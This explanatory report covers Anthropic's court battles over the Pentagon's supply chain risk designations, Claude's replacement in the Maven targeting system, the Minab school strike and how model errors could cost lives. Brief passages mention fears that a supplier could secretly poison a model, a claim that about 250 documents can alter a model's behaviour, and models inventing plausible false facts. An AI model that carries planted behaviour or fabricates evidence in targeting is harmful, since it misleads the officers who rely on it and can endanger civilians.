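| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance by the law itself | Required in advance, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

The last row shows why Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. A supplier has 60 days to challenge a FASCSA exclusion (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), and only one court can review it. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in the federal trial court in San Francisco, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

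### The March injunction

Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which blocks the disputed action while the case continues. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quoted the judge rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the law allowed the government to brand an American company this way.

The injunction restored the situation as it was before the posts of 27 February. Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch lawfully to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

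### Judge Lin's final ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the case without a trial, finding no real dispute about the facts that mattered. The 59-page order covers free speech, fair procedure and the meaning of Section 3252.

To win its First Amendment retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Government lawyers argued that the dispute was a contract negotiation and involved no speech. Lin disagreed, reasoning that the proper limits on the government's use of AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in contract talks.

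Most of the evidence of motive came from what the officials wrote. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and in his memorandum Michael treated the company's behavior in the press as a reason for calling it a risk.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one in the government had recorded a concern about supply chain risk before the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

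The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggested. Amodei's public statement of 26 February was also Anthropic's refusal, so the punishment announced the next day could have been a response to the refusal rather than to the public criticism. Hegseth had also threatened the designation two days before the statement. The breadth of the response is harder to explain as a contract matter, because the Pentagon could have removed Claude from its own systems without forbidding a boot supplier to use Claude to answer customers' emails.

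Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin refused to apply the more lenient test used for employers and customers because the government had gone well beyond ending a contract, and added that Anthropic would win under that test anyway. At the hearing, a government lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

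**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to hear from a company before taking away something the company has a legal right to. Lin found that Anthropic had lost its right to be considered for government work and its good reputation. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company." That court had required the government to give notice before applying such a label unless it showed a particular need for urgency.

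Lin found that the government had shown none in Anthropic's case. Secrecy was not an obstacle either, since the government later filed its entire record on the court's public docket. An earlier hearing might also have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed copies of Claude.

Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" in Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon had described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term and offered to help the Pentagon switch away if it disagreed. Lin reasoned that the law would hardly restrict the Pentagon if a supplier became an adversary whenever the Pentagon found it too stubborn to trust.

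Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and the Pentagon's regulations required. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. He said a reorganization had given his office that job, but he did not say that anyone had changed the regulation.

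Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, before Michael wrote the justification on Monday and Hegseth signed the finding on Tuesday. This sequence made the official reasons look less credible, and Lin concluded that they appeared to be a pretext.

### The government's continued dealings with Anthropic

Lin also compared the government's warnings about Anthropic with its conduct toward it, including Michael's "very close" email and Hegseth's threat to force the company to supply Claude. The government then sought access to Mythos, a newer Anthropic model used to find and fix security flaws in software.

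Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before announcing its cybersecurity program, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Ten days later, Amodei discussed working together on Mythos with senior White House officials. News reports cited in the order indicated that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. The government gave the court no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered a possible saboteur.

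Lin's inference is persuasive on this point. The danger the government described in court was that Anthropic would secretly poison a model. A poisoned model that inspected secure government software could do great damage, and the NSA is itself part of the Pentagon. An agency could let Mythos search for software flaws, with its own engineers checking each one, and still not want Claude helping to plan a strike, but that would not explain why it accepted the risk of a poisoned model.

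### What Lin ordered and what she left alone

Lin rejected some of Anthropic's claims, including one that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and others about individual agencies. For example, Anthropic claimed that the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had taken final action, but the record showed only interim steps.

Lin nonetheless set aside the designation and found a permanent injunction justified, with the terms to follow in a separate order. She refused to delay it by even seven days, noting that the government had been under the preliminary injunction for five months without showing any harm. As in March, the Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

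Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepted that judges should review national security claims but thought Lin had given too little weight to the Pentagon's need for certainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin allowed, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic an adversary.

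### The D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the exclusion

In the FASCSA case, by contrast, a D.C. Circuit panel of Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The panel called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not try to answer them, instead comparing the harm to each side.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could not recover, but saw those losses as mainly financial. They noted that Amodei had said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and that the refusal had been good publicity for the company. They thought that making the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical AI during a war would be a serious intrusion, compared with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

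One court could therefore block a designation in March and another could leave one in force in April without disagreeing on the law. The D.C. Circuit also agreed to speed up the case and asked the parties to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery, and whether the Pentagon had yet taken any action the court could review.

More than a dozen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including employees of OpenAI and Google and a group of 149 former judges. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists one outside brief supporting the Pentagon, from Thayer.

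By the 19 May hearing, the judges were divided. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," while Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach."

### The ruling of 25 September

In a majority opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by FASCSA. The court gave three main reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had blocked government users more than once, and a disagreement over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

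On the majority's reading, a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the rule applies to all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive."

If Claude refuses to rank the officer's forty sites, the officer loses the use of the product at a critical moment, whether Anthropic wanted to obstruct the strike or had only trained Claude to be cautious about killing. On the majority's reading, the refusal could count as manipulation in either case.

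The wording of FASCSA partly supports this reading. Congress wrote "any person" where Section 3252 has "an adversary," and it attached "maliciously" only to introducing an unwanted function. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific examples before it, which would make "manipulate" mean something underhanded. A refusal that a supplier has openly described to its customer does not fit that meaning well.

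The majority's reading could also cover other major AI companies, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. FASCSA would still require the Pentagon to find that excluding a company was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. How much that requirement protects a supplier depends on how closely judges examine the finding, and the D.C. Circuit majority considered balancing a new technology's risks to be the defense secretary's responsibility.

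On free speech, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. The court rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons, then given the company a fair chance to contest it. The court's docket shows that Anthropic received the government's decision on reconsideration in early June.

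Henderson's dissent addressed whether Anthropic fell within FASCSA's definition of a supply chain risk. The majority's case is weakest on that definition, because the rest of its reasoning about risk depends on reading "manipulate" broadly.

### Where the two rulings conflict

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because it was not an adversary likely to commit sabotage | Yes, because its restrictions could keep Claude from working as the Pentagon intended | Not directly; the laws define the risk differently |
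| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term | Yes |
| Was notice after the decision enough? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes | Largely, though FASCSA expressly allows delayed notice |
| Did the evidence justify the decision? | No | Yes | Partly; the courts weighed many of the same events under different definitions |
| Could Hegseth bar contractors from all business with Anthropic? | No | The court was reviewing only the FASCSA exclusion | No |

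The courts conflict most clearly over motive. The First Amendment is the same whichever law the Pentagon uses, and the same officials made both findings on the same day. But Lin considered the designation together with the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contained the most hostile language and went far beyond military contracts. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit also described the speech differently. Lin asked whether the government had punished Anthropic for taking the contract dispute to the public. The D.C. Circuit's summary of its holding refers to the company's support for AI regulation. The majority's answer does not fully address Lin's point, because a government could be indifferent to Anthropic's views on regulation and still want to punish it for embarrassing the Pentagon.

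The disagreement over the military operation is mainly about what the law allows the Pentagon to infer from it. Lin stressed that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation. The majority considered it enough that the episode had left the Pentagon uncertain. Uncertainty is much easier to show than a likelihood of sabotage, and almost any serious argument with a supplier could produce it.

Neither court has to follow the other. The D.C. Circuit ranks above a trial court, but its decisions do not bind judges in California, who follow Ninth Circuit precedent. Lin's ruling could not lift the FASCSA exclusion because Congress had barred her court from reviewing it.

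### What remains in force for contractors

Under the two rulings, Claude remains shut out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. The Pentagon cannot use the Section 3252 designation or enforce Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company. The civilian agencies that Lin ruled against cannot carry out Trump's order to drop Anthropic, though they can choose another supplier for legitimate reasons.

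Losing the Section 3252 case therefore changes little in practice for the Pentagon as long as the FASCSA exclusion stands. It matters far more to companies with both military and civilian customers, such as a contractor that makes maintenance software for Navy submarines and billing software for hospitals.

- It may use Claude in the hospital software. Hegseth's post would have forbidden this, but government lawyers conceded that he had no legal authority for that ban. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the Pentagon had not prohibited contractors from using Claude in work for other customers.
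- It may not hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on the submarine software or build Claude into it for the Pentagon.
- Its programmers might want to use an ordinary Claude license to help write the submarine software. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government told Lin's court that the Section 3252 designation would not prevent this. But the government was describing the designation that Lin later overturned, so its assurance does not settle what the FASCSA exclusion covers. The Pentagon also said it could forbid the practice by other means.

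Cautious contractors may avoid Claude even where using it is legal. Lin recorded that more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor for Food and Drug Administration work, which has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic made these estimates as a party to the lawsuit, and the injunction prevented most of the measures from being tested.

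CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling widened the range of conduct that could count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. A company that wants to limit how the military uses its product now has to consider that the Pentagon may not only reject the product but also forbid other contractors to supply it.

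### The rehearing petition and the California appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). According to Bot Mutiny, the petition argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that FASCSA requires, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. The Hesai decision, which required notice before a damaging label, is probably one of them. The Pentagon declined to comment.

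Full-court rehearings are rare, but Anthropic's chances may be better than usual. Morse predicted that the court would agree to one, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. No decision on the petition appears to have become public by early December.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's final ruling in the California case, but there is no clear public confirmation that it did. The government's earlier appeal concerned only the March injunction, which the final ruling has largely superseded.

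Even if the full D.C. Circuit took the case, Claude would not automatically return to Pentagon contracts. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion, so Anthropic would need either a new order suspending it or a final ruling in its favor.

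## Which models does the military now use for classified work, and for what?

The military now uses OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in the classified Maven Smart System, which previously used Claude as its language model. The Pentagon has also cleared six other companies to work on its classified networks, though some provide cloud services or chips rather than a frontier model. It has revealed little about which models staff use outside Maven, or for which tasks.

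### The agreements of 1 May

On the morning of 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. Oracle joined a few hours later, so some accounts list seven companies and others eight. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight and allows "lawful operational use," close to the wording Anthropic had refused. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that the agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and "Impact Level 7," a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

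The Pentagon described all eight as "frontier artificial intelligence companies" and did not specify what each would supply. On CNBC that day, Emil Michael distinguished between companies that sell their own models, companies that offer open-source ones, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) named OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as the companies providing top-tier models.

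| Company | What it mainly offers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models (ChatGPT) |
| Google | Models (Gemini) and its own cloud |
| SpaceX | Models (Grok), through xAI, which is now part of SpaceX |
| Reflection | Open-source models; a startup that Nvidia backs |
| Nvidia | The chips that run most AI models; it also publishes open models |
| Microsoft | Cloud services, through which it also sells OpenAI's models |
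| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services, which hosted Claude for Palantir |
| Oracle | Cloud services |

Oracle (2026) described its role as providing infrastructure on which the Pentagon can run "any model." Nvidia's role is less clear, since it could supply chips, models or both.

The open-source companies could matter more than their size suggests. The developer of an open model publishes the model file, so the Pentagon could run it on its own servers and retrain it to refuse fewer requests, and the developer could not later take that copy away. But Reflection had not publicly released any model by 6 July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Hegseth in a letter why the Pentagon had chosen the company.

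Of the eight companies, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had established frontier models of their own as potential replacements for Claude, and all three had already reached classified agreements before 1 May. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still finalizing their contracts. The announcements did not include start dates or payments.

Warren (2026) also asked for the full contracts and asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms. She cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use." Officials could have wanted that and also been sincere about not depending on one supplier, since having several suppliers gives a buyer both a more secure supply and more bargaining power.

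### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map and lets staff go from spotting a possible target to ordering a strike without changing programs. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering such data and 3 percent analyzing it.

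Suppose one of the officer's forty sites is a missile launcher parked beside a factory. Public demonstrations and Palantir's documents suggest that it would reach the list roughly like this:

1. A computer-vision model, which is trained to recognize objects in images, finds the launcher in a satellite picture and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst checks the label.
2. Maven puts the launcher on the map alongside other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces and civilians.
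3. The officer asks a language model, in ordinary English, which launchers have been active this week and which matter most. The model reads the reports and detections that Maven gives it, then proposes a ranking.
4. A separate algorithm suggests aircraft or missiles for the strike, and the officer compares them by distance, fuel and time to the target.
5. Someone with the authority to do so orders the strike. Staff then watch the results through Maven and update the list.

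The language model is used mainly in the third step. Palantir connects it to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which also lets staff ask questions about documents they upload and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts work out what an enemy intends. They also help with paperwork, such as checking the rules on what intelligence the United States may share with an ally.

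Klare (2026) wrote in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Staff can make such requests without specialist training, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that chatbots had made Maven usable by a far wider range of people.

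Claude was only one part of a larger system. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argued that commentators were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting in Iran, because Maven mattered more. That fits how Maven works, since its computer-vision models can find a launcher without Claude. But Claude's contribution may still be large. An official at the geospatial agency told the journalist Katrina Manson, for a book on Maven, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

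That estimate comes from one anonymous official and measures speed, not accuracy. CSIS contends that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," but its best evidence comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Exercises are a weaker test of how often such a small team would pick the wrong building in a real war.

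Whichever models it uses, the Pentagon plans to keep Maven. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record," a permanent item in the defense budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system for the 2027 fiscal year. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, but it extrapolates from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months.

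### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Palantir advertises its software as able to work with many different models, and its commercial customers can switch between them fairly easily. On classified networks, however, Claude was the only model Maven had used. Michael explained that he could not "just turn on a few other models," because connecting them to such heavily protected systems takes a lot of work. Staff also have to check that instructions and tools designed around Claude still produce sensible answers from a different model.

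By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work in Maven and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago."

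He did not say whether the 90 percent referred to users, software programs or requests to the models. The remaining 10 percent could include the systems that were hardest to change.

On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The 180 days allowed by the March removal order had ended about a month earlier. But the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven only days before, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's "months ago."

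Both accounts could be partly true. Michael may have meant that staff had switched to other models for their daily work, while the BBC's sources may have meant that Claude was still installed, perhaps as a backup or inside a few older tools. Or Michael may have exaggerated the progress. The Pentagon has not published enough detail to show which explanation is right, but the later statement is better evidence of when Claude's use ended.

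Vincent reported that Michael praised the replacements, saying Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them." But he was defending a switch he had helped to force, and he offered no test results. A faster answer is useful to an officer only if the ranking is at least as good. Warren had asked in July how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a particular task. An answer would be the most useful evidence here.

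His case for keeping several models is stronger, because the leading model changes often and any supplier could fall behind. But staff have to keep the alternatives tested and ready.

### AI in the war with Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. The six-month phase-out let the military keep using Claude during the war.

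US commanders have confirmed that they used AI but have said little about how. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in a video briefing on 11 March that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds." Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* noted that Cooper did not name the tools and that he stressed that people always make the final decision to strike. The next day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described Maven's targeting functions at a Palantir conference. Klare presented those remarks as describing how the military used Maven in Iran.

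Claude's part in the campaign is known mainly from unnamed sources. The Washington Post's account of Maven's targeting role, which OODA Loop excerpted, relied on three people familiar with the system. The Post reported that Maven, which had Claude built in, helped the military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS put the first day's total at more than 1,000 and called that ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House said US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defenses.

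A thousand targets in a day averages one about every 86 seconds. The time spent checking each target would have differed from that, because many people worked at once and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. The rate still shows how much checking the military had to do. Cooper said that people made the final decision, but he didn't say how long they had to make it.

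Several basic facts are still missing from the public record:

- how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed, and how many came from plans that staff had drawn up without it;
- whether Claude ranked targets in actual operations, or mostly summarized reports and answered questions;
- how often staff rejected a recommendation;
- how often the recommendations were wrong.

Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of target selection, which tools it uses, and how it checks the accuracy of their output.

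### The strike on the school in Minab

No official investigation made public by early December appears to have linked civilian deaths in the war to AI-assisted targeting. But people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review have described such a link in the war's best-known civilian disaster, the first-day bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts of the dead exceed 170. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

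The New York Times reported on 11 March that officials thought the mistaken strike on a school in Iran was probably due to human error and unlikely to have resulted from new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also rejected the early speculation about AI. But in May, Klare described a preliminary Central Command assessment which found that intelligence maps did not show the site's conversion from military to civilian use, and that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Even so, Klare called AI's role unclear.

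Bloomberg published a more detailed account in October, which EconoTimes summarized. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labeled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Maven then recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day. The sources said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

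The accounts are partly compatible. The outdated record was a human failure that began long before the war. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, described specific technical failures behind the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the databases involved, did not directly address the databases' flaws. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people and software share the blame, because Maven turned the old mistake into a recommendation and staff who trusted Maven did not catch the error.

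None of this shows that Claude was at fault. Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes reported them, referred to Maven as a whole, and a simple database search for Revolutionary Guard sites could have returned the school without any language model. Bloomberg also did not report that Maven ordered the attack. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

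The Pentagon's investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, according to an official who spoke to CNN. The official attributed the delay since then to a need to examine failures that went back years. In July, the administration still had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, according to the Associated Press (2026). Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. The officials do not appear to have released the findings by early December.

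The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence. An automated comparison of each proposed target with current public maps might have flagged the school for human review, and The Decoder noted that some targeting experts want such checks. They would help only if staff had time to act on the warnings.

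### Where each company stood in December 2026

Michael's September remarks are the most recent detailed public account of which models staff use on classified networks. The table combines those remarks with the agreements and later reports, so it shows what was publicly known in early December, not a complete inventory.

| Company | Known position on classified networks | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
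| OpenAI | ChatGPT in use in Maven | How much staff use it elsewhere |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok in use in Maven | How much staff use it elsewhere |
| Google | Classified agreement since April; models in testing as a replacement for Claude in June | Whether Gemini is in Maven or in regular use elsewhere |
| Reflection | Agreement since May | Whether it has supplied a model |
| Nvidia | Agreement since May | Whether it supplies chips, models or both |
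| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Agreements since May; all run clouds that can hold classified data | Which companies' models each one hosts under the new agreements |
| Anthropic | Excluded; the Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using the company's products | Whether that includes the NSA |

Among the three main model suppliers, Google's position is the most uncertain. Michael compared ChatGPT, Grok and Claude in September but did not mention Gemini. Gemini might not have been on Maven yet, or he might just have left it out.

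The NSA is the most likely exception to Anthropic's removal. Breaking Defense noted in May that the agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban. If the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products entirely, the NSA should have stopped using Mythos too, but it is unclear whether the October statement covered the agency's use.

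## How could a model's errors cost lives?

A model's error could kill people if it puts the wrong building on a target list or leaves out a fact that would have stopped a strike, and nobody notices in time. Jeans and Seetharaman's February 2026 account of the Pentagon's push included a warning that mistakes on classified networks could be deadly, because models can make up information that sounds plausible at first glance. They credited the warning only to "AI researchers" and did not explain how a mistake might lead to deaths.

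Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has made the argument in detail. She worked on safety in fields such as aviation before working at OpenAI. She judges military AI the way engineers judge aircraft or nuclear plants, where a failure can kill people.

### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf set out her case in a written statement for her institute and in two interviews, PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026) and Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Put together, it runs like this:

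1. The harm an error does depends on the task. A language model that gets something wrong in an email hurts nobody, but the same model can get people killed if it helps choose targets.
2. Language models sometimes fabricate answers, and they do worst in situations unlike their training data. War keeps producing such situations.
3. Targeting software links several algorithms together, so a mistake by one becomes the starting point for the next.
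4. The people who are supposed to catch mistakes tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it elsewhere, especially when they have only seconds to decide.
5. A system that only advises is therefore not much safer than an autonomous weapon. If Anthropic considers its models too unreliable to control weapons, they are too unreliable to recommend targets.

Khlaaf illustrated the danger of linked systems with a case from Gaza that the Associated Press had investigated. Israeli forces were using a language model to translate intercepted Arabic, and it confused a word for "payment" with "payload," which put people on a target list. Someone caught the error, so the case also shows that human review can work.

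Her conclusion about Anthropic does not follow from unreliability alone. A weapon that is wrong one time in fifty would sometimes fire on the wrong target, but an adviser with the same error rate can still be useful if someone reliably catches the mistakes. Her argument therefore depends heavily on her claim that reviewers don't catch enough mistakes, which experiments can test.

Her figures are also weaker than her reasoning. In her written statement, Khlaaf put the accuracy of generative AI at "often" 50 percent, which is far too low for today's best models on simple questions. She told PBS that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in some situations, but that number came from an investigation that was then two years old. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, links a similar figure to desert terrain, where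 weather can quickly change the landscape. That figure describes Maven's computer vision, not the language models that rank targets or summarize reports.

In another of her examples, the Air Force believed a targeting model was 90 percent accurate, but in practice it was right only 25 percent of the time. This was also an older kind of AI, but the same problem could affect any model that the military tests under easier conditions than it will face in war.

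Khlaaf also worries about errors that an enemy might plant. She told PBS that Russia and China had published propaganda to skew what language models produce, and that Anthropic had acknowledged that about 250 documents could be enough to change a model's behavior. *Mind the Gap*, an earlier paper by Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), argued that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems, and that the military may need to keep its AI separate from commercial models.

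### Why a false answer looks like a true one

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on the request and what it has written so far. The likely answer is usually true if the relevant fact is in the documents the model was given or came up often in its training. If the fact is missing, the model can still produce a plausible answer, which may be false.

Suppose the officer with the list of forty sites asks the model when a certain warehouse last held missiles, and none of the intelligence reports give a date. The model might still answer "14 March," because a date normally follows a question like that. A junior analyst who was guessing might hesitate or leave a blank, but the model would phrase an invented date as smoothly as a real one, so the officer couldn't tell from the wording whether it had any evidence.

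*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, attributes models' errors to their reliance on "statistical inference rather than grounded verification" and concludes that some are unavoidable. Khlaaf likewise calls hallucination an inherent property of these models. Both are probably right that hallucination will not disappear completely, but an officer cannot infer from this how often it will happen, and developers can reduce the rate.

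One precaution is to make the model cite the report behind each statement. The officer could then open the report and see that it contains no date. This works only if someone reads the cited report, because a model can cite a real document that does not support its claim.

Asking the same question again is a less dependable check. If a model is guessing at random, its answers may differ and reveal the problem, but it can also make the same mistake every time. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) includes examples of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeating a wrong answer even after researchers reworded the problem. Larger models may do this less, but agreement between repeated answers doesn't prove they are correct.

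A model can produce false output without hallucinating if it accurately repeats a source that is wrong. If a model had repeated the outdated label on the school in Minab, a test for invented facts would not have caught the error, and a citation would have made it look better supported.

### How often current models are wrong

The best models of late 2026 rarely fail simple questions on a single try, but they are noticeably worse at getting the same question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try.

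The Google researchers then required each model to be right consistently, both when they repeated a question and when they asked close variants of it. The top five averaged 85.8 percent. The best scored 92.4 percent, and Faisal (2026) identified it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five could solve every group of related questions at least some of the time, so they failed mostly because they were inconsistent.

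Other models did much worse. In a comparison of 12 models that included small, fast versions, the lowest consistency score was 18.6 percent. The Pentagon's AI chief wants to use models no larger than the task requires, which is sensible for rewriting a memo but riskier for checking a target.

These scores don't measure how often models err in military work. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong, so the scores probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But deciding whether a building is a missile depot is much harder than counting mugs. The exam also tested commercial models, and the military's versions may behave differently.

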